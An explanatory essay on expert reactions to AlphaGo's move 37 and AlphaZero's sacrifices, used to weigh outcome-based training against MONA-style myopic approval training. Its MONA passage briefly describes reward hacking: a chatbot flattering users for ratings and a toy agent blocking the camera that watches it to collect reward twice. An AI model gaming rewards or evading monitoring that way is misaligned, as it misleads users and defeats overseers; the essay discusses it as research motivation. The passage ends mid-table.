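# Expert misjudgment of superhuman moves in Go and chess, and what it shows about training AI on human foresight

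## What is the difference between judging a move and judging a game's result?

A computer program first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, and Go programs overtook the best human players in the 2010s. Programs for both games now play moves that strong players would not have chosen, and some of these moves looked like mistakes to experts watching. The best known is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Korean professional Lee Sedol, in 2016. People now cite such moves as evidence in a dispute about how to train AI systems in general. The dispute is about whether a person can score each action when the system takes it, based on the consequences the person expects, or whether the system has to learn from actual outcomes.

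### How the games are won

In Go, two players take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture a stone or a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese scoring, each side counts the points its stones occupy and the empty points they enclose, and the larger total wins. White usually gets a few extra points for moving second, including a half point that prevents draws. A win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty.

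The aim in chess is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. Games can also end in a draw, and often do among strong players. The pieces differ in value, and the queen is worth the most. A sacrifice is a move that deliberately gives up a piece for some later gain.

Go grades run from around 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan through the amateur dan grades. Professionals have a separate dan scale, on which 9 is the highest grade. The steps on that scale are small enough that a 9-dan would give a 1-dan professional a head start of two or three stones at most. Because the scale stops at 9, the best player in the world has the same grade as 9-dans who are a good deal weaker. A 9-dan's verdict therefore comes from a very strong player, though not necessarily from one of the handful of strongest. The closest equivalent in chess is the grandmaster title.

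### What a game program consists of

An engine is a program that plays or analyses a game. Its parts have names that recur in every discussion of these moves.

A policy is a rule for picking a move in each position. AlphaGo's policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, that takes the board as input and gives a probability for every legal move. Value is the result a player can expect from a position, or after a particular move. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, defines value for a given policy, because what a position is worth depends on who plays on from it. A beginner may lose from a position that a master nearly always wins. Barto uses a separate symbol for the optimal value, which assumes the best possible play from then on.

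That optimal value exists for both Go and chess, but nobody can compute it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game for Go, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. Trying every line in Go would mean examining roughly 250 to the power of 150 sequences, a number with about 360 digits.

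Engines estimate the value of a position mostly by tree search. The engine tries moves from the present position, replies to those moves and replies to the replies, then scores the positions at the ends of these lines. An estimate of value lets it stop a line early, and a policy lets it skip moves that look hopeless. Engines differ widely in how they score positions and how many they search. The version of Stockfish that won the 2016 computer chess championship scored positions by features that people had devised, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and searched 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, and searched 80,000 positions a second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games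 against Stockfish.

### One game scored twice

In Légal's mate, an old chess trap, White wins in seven moves (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bc4 Bg4 4.Nc3 g6 5.Nxe5 Bxd1 6.Bxf7+ Ke7 7.Nd5 mate). White's first four moves bring out a pawn, two knights and a bishop. Meanwhile, Black lines up a bishop with one of the knights and the queen behind it, so Black can take the queen if that knight moves. On move five, White moves the knight anyway, capturing a pawn, and Black takes the queen. White's bishop then gives check, the black king moves to the only square it can, and White's other knight delivers mate.

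Outcome-based training gives no reward until the game is over. White's win then counts as +1, and the training procedure credits that +1 to all seven of White's moves, making each slightly more probable the next time the same position comes up. Black's six moves get −1 each. AlphaGo's policy learned this way in the second stage of its training, by playing against earlier versions of itself. Silver and colleagues set the reward at zero for every move before the end and at +1 or −1 for the finished game, then used that final result to adjust the policy's weights for every move. For AlphaZero, the same laboratory also scored draws as 0.

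This is crude, because Black's first move was sound but gets the same −1 as the capture of the queen, which lost the game. Working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result is called the credit assignment problem, which Barto traces to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. In games, the remedy is mainly to play many thousands of them. The sound first move then turns up in wins as well as losses, so its credits roughly cancel, while taking that queen turns up in losses. Nobody has to understand why, but the learner does have to try a move now and then to have results to average.

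In foresight-based evaluation, a rater (a person or a program) scores each move as White plays it, and the training never uses the result. Here is the same game with the credit from the result beside two imaginary raters' scores, on a scale from −1 (surely losing) to +1 (surely winning).

| White's move | Credit from the result | Rater who sees the mate | Rater who sees only a lost queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
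| 1 to 4, bringing out pieces | +1 each | +0.1 each | +0.1 each |
| 5, knight takes pawn | +1 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| 6, bishop gives check | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 7, knight gives mate | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The better rater gives move five only +0.4 because, although taking the queen loses outright, Black did not have to take it. Black could have taken the knight instead, and White would then have taken the undefended bishop and come out a pawn ahead. This is an example of Barto's point about value. The move's value depends on the opponent, so a rater has to decide what kind of opponent to assume before giving any number.

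The other rater misjudges one move in seven, but the error is serious. A learner trained on these scores will choose a quiet alternative on move five. The rater gives the check and the mate full marks, but they are possible only after the move that the rater marked down, so the learner never gets to play them.

Rating a move is also different from showing one. In its first stage of training, AlphaGo's policy network learned to copy human players by predicting their next moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the move correctly in 57.0% of the positions held back for testing. A rater instead scores moves that the learner comes up with, and may approve of one that he or she would never have found.

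### The two objectives

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put the two kinds of training into formulas. MONA, the method that these researchers at Google DeepMind propose, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Let *s* be the present position, *a* the action, *s′* the position that comes next, and *r* the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning, of which outcome-based training is a case, looks for the policy whose action maximises

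r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]  (1)

that is, reward now plus expected future reward. E stands for the expected value, and v(s′) adds up all the rewards still to come under the same policy. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can shrink each of them according to how far off it lies. In Go every reward before the last move is zero, so until then the whole of (1) sits in its right-hand term.

Strike that term out and what remains is the myopic objective:

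r(s, a)  (2)

Myopic training is training each action only on the reward for that action, with no credit from later rewards. It amounts to setting γ to 0. For a bare game of Go this would be useless, since all moves but the final one earn nothing. The foresight has to come from somewhere, and in MONA it comes from the rater:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)  (3)

Here rᴵ is whatever reward the action earns on the spot and rᴬ is the approval, the rater's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The raters' columns in the table are approvals. (Strictly, the mating move would earn the win as well, as its reward on the spot.)

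Training on the present action alone does not necessarily make play short-sighted. Barto notes that somebody who knew the optimal value of every action could play perfectly by choosing the action with the highest value each time, without looking ahead. If approvals were equal to those values, (3) would in principle be no weaker than (1). Any loss of strength must come from errors in the approvals, which is why the accuracy of experts matters so much to the dispute.

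Some methods fall between judging a move and judging the result. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts the actual rewards of the next few steps and relies on approval after that. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, writes the objective with a horizon *h*, the number of successive approvals that count towards an action. At h = 1, only the approval score of the present action counts.

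Approval can mean several things. In the strictest version that Farquhar and colleagues list, raters approve of an action if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the right choice, raters predict how useful the action is given that the system will continue the task. A Go move that needs superhuman follow-up could be poor by the strict standard and excellent by the looser one. A professional who says "I would not play that" has judged the move only by the strict standard.

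Further down their list, the rater asks someone better informed to make the prediction, or runs the task in a simulator. At the bottom, the rater lets the system finish the task for real and scores the action by its result, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. The term "foresight-based evaluation" fits the upper part of the list, where the rater predicts the result without seeing it. A game engine used as the rater is hard to classify. AlphaGo's value network can score a position without playing the game out, but it learned to do so from the results of millions of self-play games, so a learner trained on its scores would be learning indirectly from results.

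Farquhar and colleagues give reward hacking as the reason to do without results. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. It can take one step, as when a chatbot gets high ratings by telling users what they like to hear. Multi-step reward hacking needs several actions, none of which would be enough alone. In one of their toy environments, a program blocks the camera that watches it and then collects a reward twice. Objective (1) passes credit for the second reward back to the blocking of the camera, and objective (3) does not. In Go and chess, what the designers want and what they reward are the same, because the rules define winning exactly.

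### The argument from the misjudged move

The case against foresight-based evaluation then goes as follows.

1. When a program played an excellent move, experts rated it as a mistake.
2. A learner that trained on those experts' ratings, and never on results, would not have learned to play that move.
3. So human foresight cannot replace results.

One can accept the first two claims without the third. Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 "initially appeared to be a blunder" and that it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with their method. They still recommend the method for future systems and count the loss of such moves among its drawbacks.

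To say that experts rated an excellent move as a mistake is to make two factual claims. The first is about what people said during the game, before they knew the result, and only records from the time can settle it. The second is about the quality of the move. The kind of misjudgment that matters for training is a ranking error, where the expert ranks the move below a worse alternative or above a better one. A commentator who is astonished by a move has not necessarily misjudged it, since they may still think it the best on the board. Because nobody can compute optimal values for Go or chess, "worse" and "better" have to mean worse and better according to the strongest engines available.

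The statement about the learner is a counterfactual claim about training, since AlphaGo did not learn from ratings. A learner compares scores, so whether the claim is true depends as much on the scores experts would have given the other moves in the same position as on the score of the move itself. It also depends on whose ratings the learner gets, whether those raters are thinking of their own play or the program's, and what the network generalizes from its scores in many other positions.

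The conclusion generalises from one famous move to all the moves a rater would have to score, and from board games to other kinds of work. The first step would require knowing how often experts misjudge moves and how much weaker the errors make a player who learns from them. The second would require knowing whether the other work has a result that anyone can observe, and whether a high score there means what a win means in Go.

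## What did experts say about move 37, and were they wrong?

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games in Seoul in March 2016, with a million dollars for the winner. Google's running log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), lists the conditions: Chinese rules, 7.5 extra points for White, and two hours for each player, followed by three 60-second countdown periods (byo-yomi). A player who moves within the 60 seconds keeps the period. AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March and played move 37 in the second game the next day, as Black.

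### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

Go players count lines from the nearest edge of the board. Enclosing territory takes the fewest stones near the edge, because the edge forms part of the boundary, and the four outermost lines hold 240 of the 361 points. Players therefore place most of their opening stones on the third line, which is good for securing territory, or on the fourth, which is a little less secure but has more influence over the centre.

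A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side towards the centre, to press it down against the edge. The target is usually on the third line, so the shoulder hit goes on the fourth. The defender then pushes along the third line and gains about two points of territory with each stone, because there are two empty points between it and the edge. The attacker gets a wall facing the centre, and players regard this as a fair trade. If the target is on the fourth line, the shoulder hit has to go on the fifth, and the defender gains about three points with each push. Players conventionally consider that too much to give away.

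At move 36, Lee put a stone on the fourth line, near the middle of the right-hand side, and AlphaGo played a shoulder hit against it. The computer scientist Ken Regan gives the points involved in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a post he wrote between the second and third games.

| Point | Line, counted from the right edge | What it was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q11 | fourth | Lee's stone, move 36 |
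| P10 | fifth | AlphaGo's shoulder hit, move 37 |
| P7 | fifth | the "more normal move" that Redmond suggested |
| Q10 | fourth | a reply that would have firmed up White's right side |
| P11 | fifth | Lee's actual reply, move 38 |

(Retellings often get such details wrong. The web page *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* puts the move at K10, the centre of the board.) The alternative at P7 was also on the fifth line, so the objection was not only to the stone's height. P7 would have supported Black's group in the lower right corner, while P10 gave White a chance to take the side.

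Regan's own first impression was that move 37 was a beginner's move, since White could answer at Q10 and make the whole right side solid. Lee instead felt he had to defend the upper part of the board, and AlphaGo later forced him back two lines on the right as well. Move 37 also improved some earlier moves that had looked odd. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), written on the day of the game, lists two. At move 13, AlphaGo played at the top when professionals would first have extended along the bottom, and at move 15 it made a small threat that players usually save for much later. Kierulf thought move 37 made the whole plan work, and he counted ten points of black territory in that area by the end.

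### What people said, and when

According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, the commentators on DeepMind's English broadcast were Michael Redmond, a professional 9-dan, and Chris Garlock, a 3-dan from the American Go Association. The American Go Association ran a second English broadcast with Kim Myungwan, another professional 9-dan, and Andrew Jackson.

Redmond at first doubted that AlphaGo had played the move at all. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, and Regan, who was watching, writes that he took it for a mis-transmission. That suspicion was sensible, because a DeepMind programmer, Aja Huang, was placing AlphaGo's stones by hand and the commentators were copying the game from a screen, and a mistake at either step could have put a stone on the wrong point. Redmond then suggested P7 as the more normal move. Quartz's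 *It’s not a human move*, published during the match, reports that some of those watching also thought the move must be a glitch.

The best-known line from the broadcast is "I thought it was a mistake." Many later pages credit it to Redmond, but Wired, reporting at the time, attributed it to the other commentator, presumably Garlock. If Wired is right, people now quote an amateur 3-dan's remark as the considered opinion of a 9-dan. The line also appears in the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, but Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine transcript of the film, names no speakers and runs the line together with the sentence before it ("That's a very surprising move").

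The line is also ambiguous, because "mistake" can mean a bad move or a stone on the wrong point. Redmond was wondering about the second at that moment. His suspicion of a relay error shows that he found P10 very unlikely for a strong player, but not that he had judged it bad. The closest he came to ranking P10 against P7 was to call P7 more normal.

Once it was clear that the move was real, the tone changed quickly. In the film, one commentator calls it exciting and original, and another speaker says they don't know whether it is good or bad. The film-makers cut together footage from several rooms and both broadcasts, so the order of these remarks on screen is weak evidence of the order in which people made them. However, none of the speakers knew how the game would end.

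Fan Hui came closest to plainly misjudging the move. He was the European champion, a professional 2-dan who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and then helped DeepMind prepare for Lee. In the film he describes the move as a big shock and says that humans would never play it "because it's bad", but he can't say why. He then changed his mind, reportedly within about ten seconds, and saw that the move linked all the black stones into a network. Haikara, who interviewed a member of the AlphaGo team for the University of Toronto, reports that Fan called the move strange but beautiful. Fan already knew his first impression was wrong when he described it to the film-makers, and people tend to exaggerate such stories, but he had no obvious motive to invent a mistake of his own.

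He also had better reason than most to expect a mistake from AlphaGo. While preparing the program, he had found what he called a big weakness, and DeepMind's team went to Seoul knowing that AlphaGo could become "delusional" about whether a group of stones was alive or dead. It did go badly wrong in game 4, after a move by Lee. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond later decided the move should not have worked.

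A rumour about other professionals is harder to use as evidence. On the day of the game, a poster in the Go forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* mentioned comments that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at a move and rated it as the play of a 4- or 5-dan. The poster mentioned the shoulder hit in the same post, but did not identify it as the move they laughed at.

Lee's opinion of the move at the time has to be inferred from how long he took to reply. In the film, he had already gone out to smoke when Huang put the stone down, and he saw it when he came back, although one common version has him walking out of the room in shock. In Coconote's transcript, Fan Hui says that such a move normally takes a minute or two to answer and that Lee took more than twelve. Regan puts it at over 15 of the 95 minutes Lee had left, and some of the difference may be time Lee spent away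 from the board. The long think could mean that Lee was alarmed, but it could equally mean that he saw the strange move was good and needed a careful answer. He is unlikely to have dismissed it as a blunder, because players punish blunders and he answered this move by defending.

Little criticism remained after the game. "There was not a moment where I thought AlphaGo's moves were unreasonable," Lee told the press conference, as Motherboard reported. In Google's log, Redmond called the game "a beautiful, innovative game." Both men knew the result by then, so their remarks were made in hindsight.

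Redmond gave his fullest account on 11 March to the American Go E-Journal, the American Go Association's news site. Before game 2, he thought AlphaGo's openings against Fan Hui had been too orthodox and too simple for Black, who has to make up for White's extra points. He was pleased to see it play faster and less conventionally in game 2. He said the shoulder hit "really took me by surprise", but he did not say he had thought it was a bad move.

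### How AlphaGo came to play it

Redmond also said that a programmer had looked the move up in AlphaGo's records and found that "the possibility of playing that move" was about 1 in 10,000. This was AlphaGo's estimate of the probability that a *human* would play move 37, as a member of the team explains in the film and Fan Hui repeats in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. Redmond's wording makes it sound like AlphaGo's own chance of choosing the move, and others have mistaken it for a chance of winning. The way AlphaGo's search combined its parts explains both where the number comes from and why it did not stop AlphaGo from playing the move.

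The 2016 paper by Silver and colleagues describes how AlphaGo used its networks. A policy network trained to copy human moves gave the search a prior, which is the probability that a human would play a given move in a given position. The team also had a stronger policy network, which had trained further by playing against itself, but the copying network worked better in the search. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single one. The value network learned from the results of games that the stronger network played against itself.

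The search then runs many thousands of times from the position on the board. On each run it goes down one line of moves, at every step picking the move with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a)  (4)

Q is the average value that earlier runs have found behind the move, on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). The second term is a bonus for moves that look plausible and have had little attention:

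u(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))  (5)

N(s) counts all the runs through the position, N(s, a) counts those that tried move *a*, and *c* is a constant, which Silver and colleagues set to 5. When a run reaches a position that isn't yet in the search tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a game that a smaller, faster policy plays out to the end. It then uses this average to update Q for every move in that run. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most runs.

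Suppose there are only two candidate moves. The ordinary move has a prior of 40%, and after many runs its average value, Q, has settled at +0.05. The odd move has a prior of 0.01%, the same 1 in 10,000, and no run has tried it yet, so its Q counts as 0.

| Runs so far | Ordinary move, Q + u | Odd move, Q + u | Next run goes to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.05 + 0.063 = 0.113 | 0 + 0.016 = 0.016 | ordinary move |
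| 10,000 | 0.05 + 0.020 = 0.070 | 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 | ordinary move |
| 17,100 | 0.05 + 0.0153 = 0.0653 | 0 + 0.0654 = 0.0654 | odd move |
| 17,101, if the first try scored +0.15 | 0.065 | 0.15 + 0.033 = 0.183 | odd move |
| 17,101, if the first try scored −0.10 | 0.065 | −0.10 + 0.033 = −0.067 | ordinary move |

The odd move's bonus grows with the square root of the total number of runs, while the ordinary move's bonus shrinks, so the search first tries the odd move after about 17,000 runs. If that try goes badly, the search doesn't try the move again until about 376,000 runs have passed. If it goes well, the next run tries the move again. After a thousand tries, the bonus is less than 0.0001 and no longer matters, so the search keeps choosing the odd move only because its Q is still higher than the ordinary move's. After another 16,000 or so runs, the odd move has had more runs than the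 ordinary move, and AlphaGo plays it.

So a low prior delays the search from trying a move, and the move's value then determines whether the search keeps exploring it. In this example, a search that stopped at 15,000 runs would never have looked at the odd move. Redmond understood from the programmers that move 37 had been "on the edge of AlphaGo's search". Bailey (2017) notes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that nothing in the AlphaGo paper guarantees that the search tries every legal move even once. AlphaGo might not have played move 37 if it had met the same position again, and another AlphaGo, trained in the same way with different random choices, might not have valued the move highly.

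Bailey also asks where the high value came from. The fast policy that finishes the games had learned from human moves, so she reasons that the credit belongs to the value network, and therefore to self-play. This is plausible but not certain. A playout ends in an actual win or loss, and even human-like moves from a good position will win more often than they lose, as she allows. Either way, the part of AlphaGo that had learned to imitate people put the move near the bottom of its list, and the search kept it because of estimates that came from results. That is why people cite the move in favour of outcome-based training. (The comparison with raters is loose, though, since the policy network predicted people's moves and not their ratings.)

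The 1 in 10,000 estimate calls for some caution because it is based on human games mostly between strong amateurs, so at best it describes how they play. It is also hard to check, since telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 3,000 would take tens of thousands of similar positions. In the film, a member of the team says professional commentators were almost unanimous that no human would have chosen the move.

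The program that played Lee was also newer than the published one, the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. The film shows the team packing "version 18" for Seoul. DeepMind described this version only later, when it published a successor, AlphaGo Zero. Both networks in the version that played Lee were larger than in the published one, and its value network had learned from games that the full program, including search, had played against itself. The design was otherwise mostly the same, so the example above should roughly apply, though perhaps with different constants.

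### Was it a good move?

Regan pointed out that in 2016 only AlphaGo could check the human experts' opinions. He noted that a page of expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, while AlphaGo's estimate was said to show a steady advantage for Black late in the game. On the day of the game, the American Go E-Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said AlphaGo had been confident from the midway point, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

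Some independent engines are now much stronger than any professional. People mostly check old games with KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself. The game designer Frank Lantz reports that in 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat it by two games to one, even with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Three accounts of KataGo's evaluation of move 37 are in circulation, and at first sight they disagree.

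| Whose account | What KataGo shows |
| --- | --- |
| AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), from a site for game analysis | It would make another exchange first, then play exactly the same move |
| David Wu, KataGo's main developer | A recent network gives the move a prior of about 25%. The evaluation hardly changes through it or the next two or three moves, and there were other moves about equally good |
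| Another player who checked the game | Very good but not optimal, with no shift in the chance of winning. Lee's reply was the best one |

The first and third can both be true. An exchange is a move together with its expected answer, so if KataGo would make one before the shoulder hit, its top choice for move 37 is a different move. Someone could therefore report that KataGo agrees with AlphaGo, based on the plan, or that AlphaGo's move was not optimal, based on the ranking for that turn. People who say simply that modern engines rate the move as correct are presumably thinking of the plan. Wu's account fits both, because it has several moves close together at the top, and a different network or a longer search can then easily change which comes first.

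Wu's 25% can be compared with the 1 in 10,000, though the two don't measure quite the same thing. AlphaGo's prior was a prediction of human play, while KataGo's is a first guess at the best move, made before any search by a network that learned from its own games. The shoulder hit is one of the obvious candidates in that first guess. Wu, a mid-dan amateur, describes the move as a matter of judgment more than calculation, with no critical tactics to work out. That is a reason to trust the engines here, since he says top professionals can still sometimes outcalculate them in sharp tactical fights.

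In the popular story, the move also won the game. Google DeepMind (2026) writes, ten years later, that commentators first thought it a mistake "but it proved to be decisive", and the Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun repeated the story in the same week. Hassabis had earlier called it the critical move, in the exhibition text from Google Arts & Culture. But engines evaluate the position about the same before and after the move, which contradicts the claim if "decisive" means that the move changed who was likely to win. Most explanations of the defeat given at the time also contradict it. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that Lee had a pretty good chance up to the middle game and fell behind after a few slack moves. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan, blamed mistakes that Lee made in byo-yomi. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reported that Lee was outclassed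 in the centre in the middle game. Lee said that he never felt he was leading, which is a gloomier view of the game but does not single out move 37.

The move may have mattered in a weaker sense, through its effect on Lee. He used about a sixth of his remaining time answering it, and he ended the game in his last byo-yomi period, making the errors that Yoo described. Nobody can say whether another quarter of an hour would have saved the game, but Regan thought the move was a blow "in human terms". KataGo's evaluation leaves out this effect because it is based on play at KataGo's own strength from that point on, by a player whom surprise doesn't affect. Against Lee that afternoon, the move could have been worth somewhat more than the engines show. This would not make the shoulder hit a deep move, though, since a move can unsettle an opponent merely by being strange.

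### What exactly did the experts get wrong?

Experts who suspected a glitch were wrong, and they found out within minutes. Others said that no human would have played the move. They were probably right about players in 2016, and AlphaGo's own policy network had also estimated that a human was very unlikely to play it. Neither remark was a judgment about whether the move was better or worse than another.

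Fan Hui's first impression that the move was bad was a misjudgment in the strict sense, because it ranked the move below others when, by KataGo's judgment, it belonged at or near the top. If the accounts of him are right, he changed his mind before the game was over and without being told the result. A rater who had to score the move at a glance would have marked it down, but might have marked it up given a little longer. Garlock, a weaker player, made the same kind of error if he was the one who called the move a "mistake" and if he meant its quality.

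Most versions of the story rely on Redmond, but the evidence that he misjudged anything is weak. He was surprised, suspected an error in relaying the move, and named a more normal one. If he would have rated P7 above P10, he may well have been wrong, but no published engine verdict compares those two points, and Wu said other moves were about equally good without naming them. Nothing Lee said or did shows that he thought the move was poor.

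When raters rank moves wrongly in training, the loss is the difference in value between the move the learner ends up playing and the one it passed over. Several moves in this position had almost the same value, so a learner whose raters steered it away from move 37, the shoulder hit, and toward one of the others would have lost almost nothing. The raters would have done real damage only if they had preferred a bad move.

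That is the loss from following the convention against fifth-line shoulder hits in a single position. The convention applies in every game, and in some positions the alternatives will be worse than they were on 10 March 2016.

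## Did strong players misjudge AlphaZero's sacrifices?

In chess's version of the move 37 story, AlphaZero beat Stockfish by giving up pawns and pieces for no visible return, and grandmasters first took these moves for mistakes. The evidence that experts misjudged the moves is weaker for chess than for Go, because commentators watched AlphaGo play live, while the public first saw AlphaZero's games together with the news that it had won.

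### Giving up material with no win in sight

Players usually value a knight or bishop at roughly three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. In Légal's mate, White can calculate the result of the queen sacrifice in advance because the sequence is short. A player making a long-term sacrifice can't do this. The player gives up material for activity, such as open lines for the rooks or an enemy king trapped in a corner, and expects to benefit many moves later. To judge the trade, the player has to estimate the position's value, and a rater would have to do the same.

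AlphaZero and the Stockfish of the time evaluated positions differently, as grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Women's International Master Natasha Regan explain in *Game Changer* (2019). Stockfish added up its hundreds of hand-made features, and its score for a position was the score of the best line it had found. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, told Sadler and Regan that traditional engines give a feature such as piece mobility much the same weight in every position. That weight has to be low, or mobility would distort the score in positions where it hardly matters. AlphaZero's network could learn where mobility matters and give it a high weight there.

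The two programs also reported different quantities. Stockfish gave its score in pawns, while AlphaZero averaged the values of the lines it had searched and gave an expected score, in which a win counts as 100% and a draw as 50%.

DeepMind let Sadler and Regan see unpublished games and evaluations, so their book is unusually well informed, though not independent.

### The two matches

Silver and colleagues announced the first match in a preprint in December 2017. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a second match a year later in the *Science* paper *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

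| | First match | Second match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 threads |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |

Complaints about the first match came quickly. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the time control and the settings strange. *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, a forum post by the user Pineta, copies his statement from Chess.com. Stockfish's developers had put much work into making it spend extra time at critical moments, and a fixed minute for every move made that work useless. Ken Regan (2017), in *Truth From Zero?*, adds that Stockfish played without its opening book and its tables of perfect endgame play. Its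 hash memory, where an engine stores positions it has already scored, was also said to be too small for so many threads. An open letter on the Stockfish forum, quoted by the blog Chess for All Ages (2018), objected that the version in the match was more than a year old.

These complaints matter because a sacrifice that beats a handicapped opponent may be unsound. AlphaZero still won the second match, against a better-equipped Stockfish, but by less. Its score in the first match corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo rating points, and its score in the second to about 52. (ChessBase gave +104 for the second match, which does not fit the published result.) Slower games may explain some of the drop, because they produce more draws. Lai told Sadler and Regan that when AlphaZero played itself, it drew 70–80% of the fast games late in its training and over 90% of games at tournament speed.

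Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaZero against a newer Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, and it beat both by a large margin. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, notes that Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had only a thirtieth of the time.

DeepMind first released ten games, all AlphaZero wins, picked from the 100. It released 210 more with the *Science* paper, in two sets, and the first ten games in each set are Sadler's favourites. The best-known sacrifices therefore come from games chosen for their impressive play, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often such moves fail.

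### A pawn in the endgame

One of Sadler's favourites is a 2018 game that the book calls "Endgame class", in which AlphaZero played Black against Stockfish. After White's 31st move, each side had two rooks, two minor pieces (bishops or knights) and six pawns. AlphaZero had a pawn far up the board on a3, where it blocked White's a2-pawn and made it a target. AlphaZero gave away the a3-pawn, which Sadler considered one of Black's strongest assets.

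| Moves | What happened | Pawns, White–Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31...c5 32.Nc2 g5 33.Nxa3 | Black drives the knight back to a square from which it attacks the a3-pawn, then lets White take the pawn | 6–5 |
| 33...g4 34.Kg1 g3 | Black's pawns advance and shut in White's king | 6–5 |
| 35.Be3 Ra8 to 46...Bc4+ | A black rook uses the newly opened a-file, and a bishop takes away the king's last way out | 5–4 |
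| 50...Rxa2 | Black wins the pawn back | 4–4 |
| 57...Bc5 | White resigns, because Black's c-pawn will get through to become a queen | 4–4 |

Apart from a brief exchange of pawns, AlphaZero waited 17 moves to win the pawn back, and it won the game after 24. White's king never left its corner. The white knight ended up on f6, which looked like a good square, but from there it could not help stop the c-pawn.

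Sadler expected AlphaZero to exchange a bishop for the knight and then play against the a2-pawn. He writes that his plan "probably wasn't a bad plan" and that AlphaZero's strategy took him "completely by surprise". At move 40, seven moves after the sacrifice, White was a pawn up but already in difficulty. Sadler looked for an improvement for White there, and the engines he used did not find clear equality.

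AlphaZero's win shows that 31...c5 was good enough against Stockfish 8, but it doesn't show that the move was better than Sadler's plan, which might have won too.

### A rook for a knight

In the game that the book calls "Risky rooks", from the first match, AlphaZero had White and gave up a pawn on move eight. Keene (2019), in a newspaper column also titled *Game changer*, gives the moves and marks Black's 15th move as new. People had therefore already played the pawn sacrifice, and AlphaZero had arrived by self-play at an idea that human players knew.

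The stranger sacrifice came much later. By move 45 AlphaZero was two pawns down, and Stockfish retreated its queen to h8, in the corner behind its own king. After 46.Qb4 Nc5 47.Rxc5 bxc5, AlphaZero had given up a rook for a knight and was about four pawns behind by the usual values. After AlphaZero's next three moves, 48.Qh4, 49.Rf6 and 50.Qf4, Stockfish could not move its queen without losing it for a rook or less. Stockfish shuffled its other pieces and pushed pawns until move 56, when it gave up the queen for a rook. It resigned four moves later.

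Black was ahead on material at move 50, but its queen had nowhere to go. A queen is counted as nine pawns because it can usually reach so much of the board.

Sadler calls Stockfish's retreat to the corner, 45...Qh8, a strange move, but reports that his engines also chose it after six hours or more of analysis, so the fixed minute per move does not explain it. It may have been the least bad move in an already difficult position, in which case Stockfish had made its mistake earlier.

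### What the evaluations showed

Sadler and Regan print AlphaZero's own numbers for a position from "Exactly how to attack", a 2018 game in which Sadler counted seven pawn sacrifices. At move 30 AlphaZero, playing White, was two pawns down, and its expected score was 65.7%. That score could come from many wins and some losses, or from winning about a third of the time and drawing the rest. The figures below come from the start of its search, after it had examined only 64 positions.

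| Candidate | AlphaZero's first impression (prior) | Expected score after a brief look | Rank by expected score, of 19 moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30.Bd3 | 29.8% | 60.1% | 17th |
| 30.Bf3 | 18.8% | 64.5% | 13th |
| 30.c6 | 16.2% | 77.3% | 2nd |
| 30.d5 | 10.2% | 87.1% | 1st |

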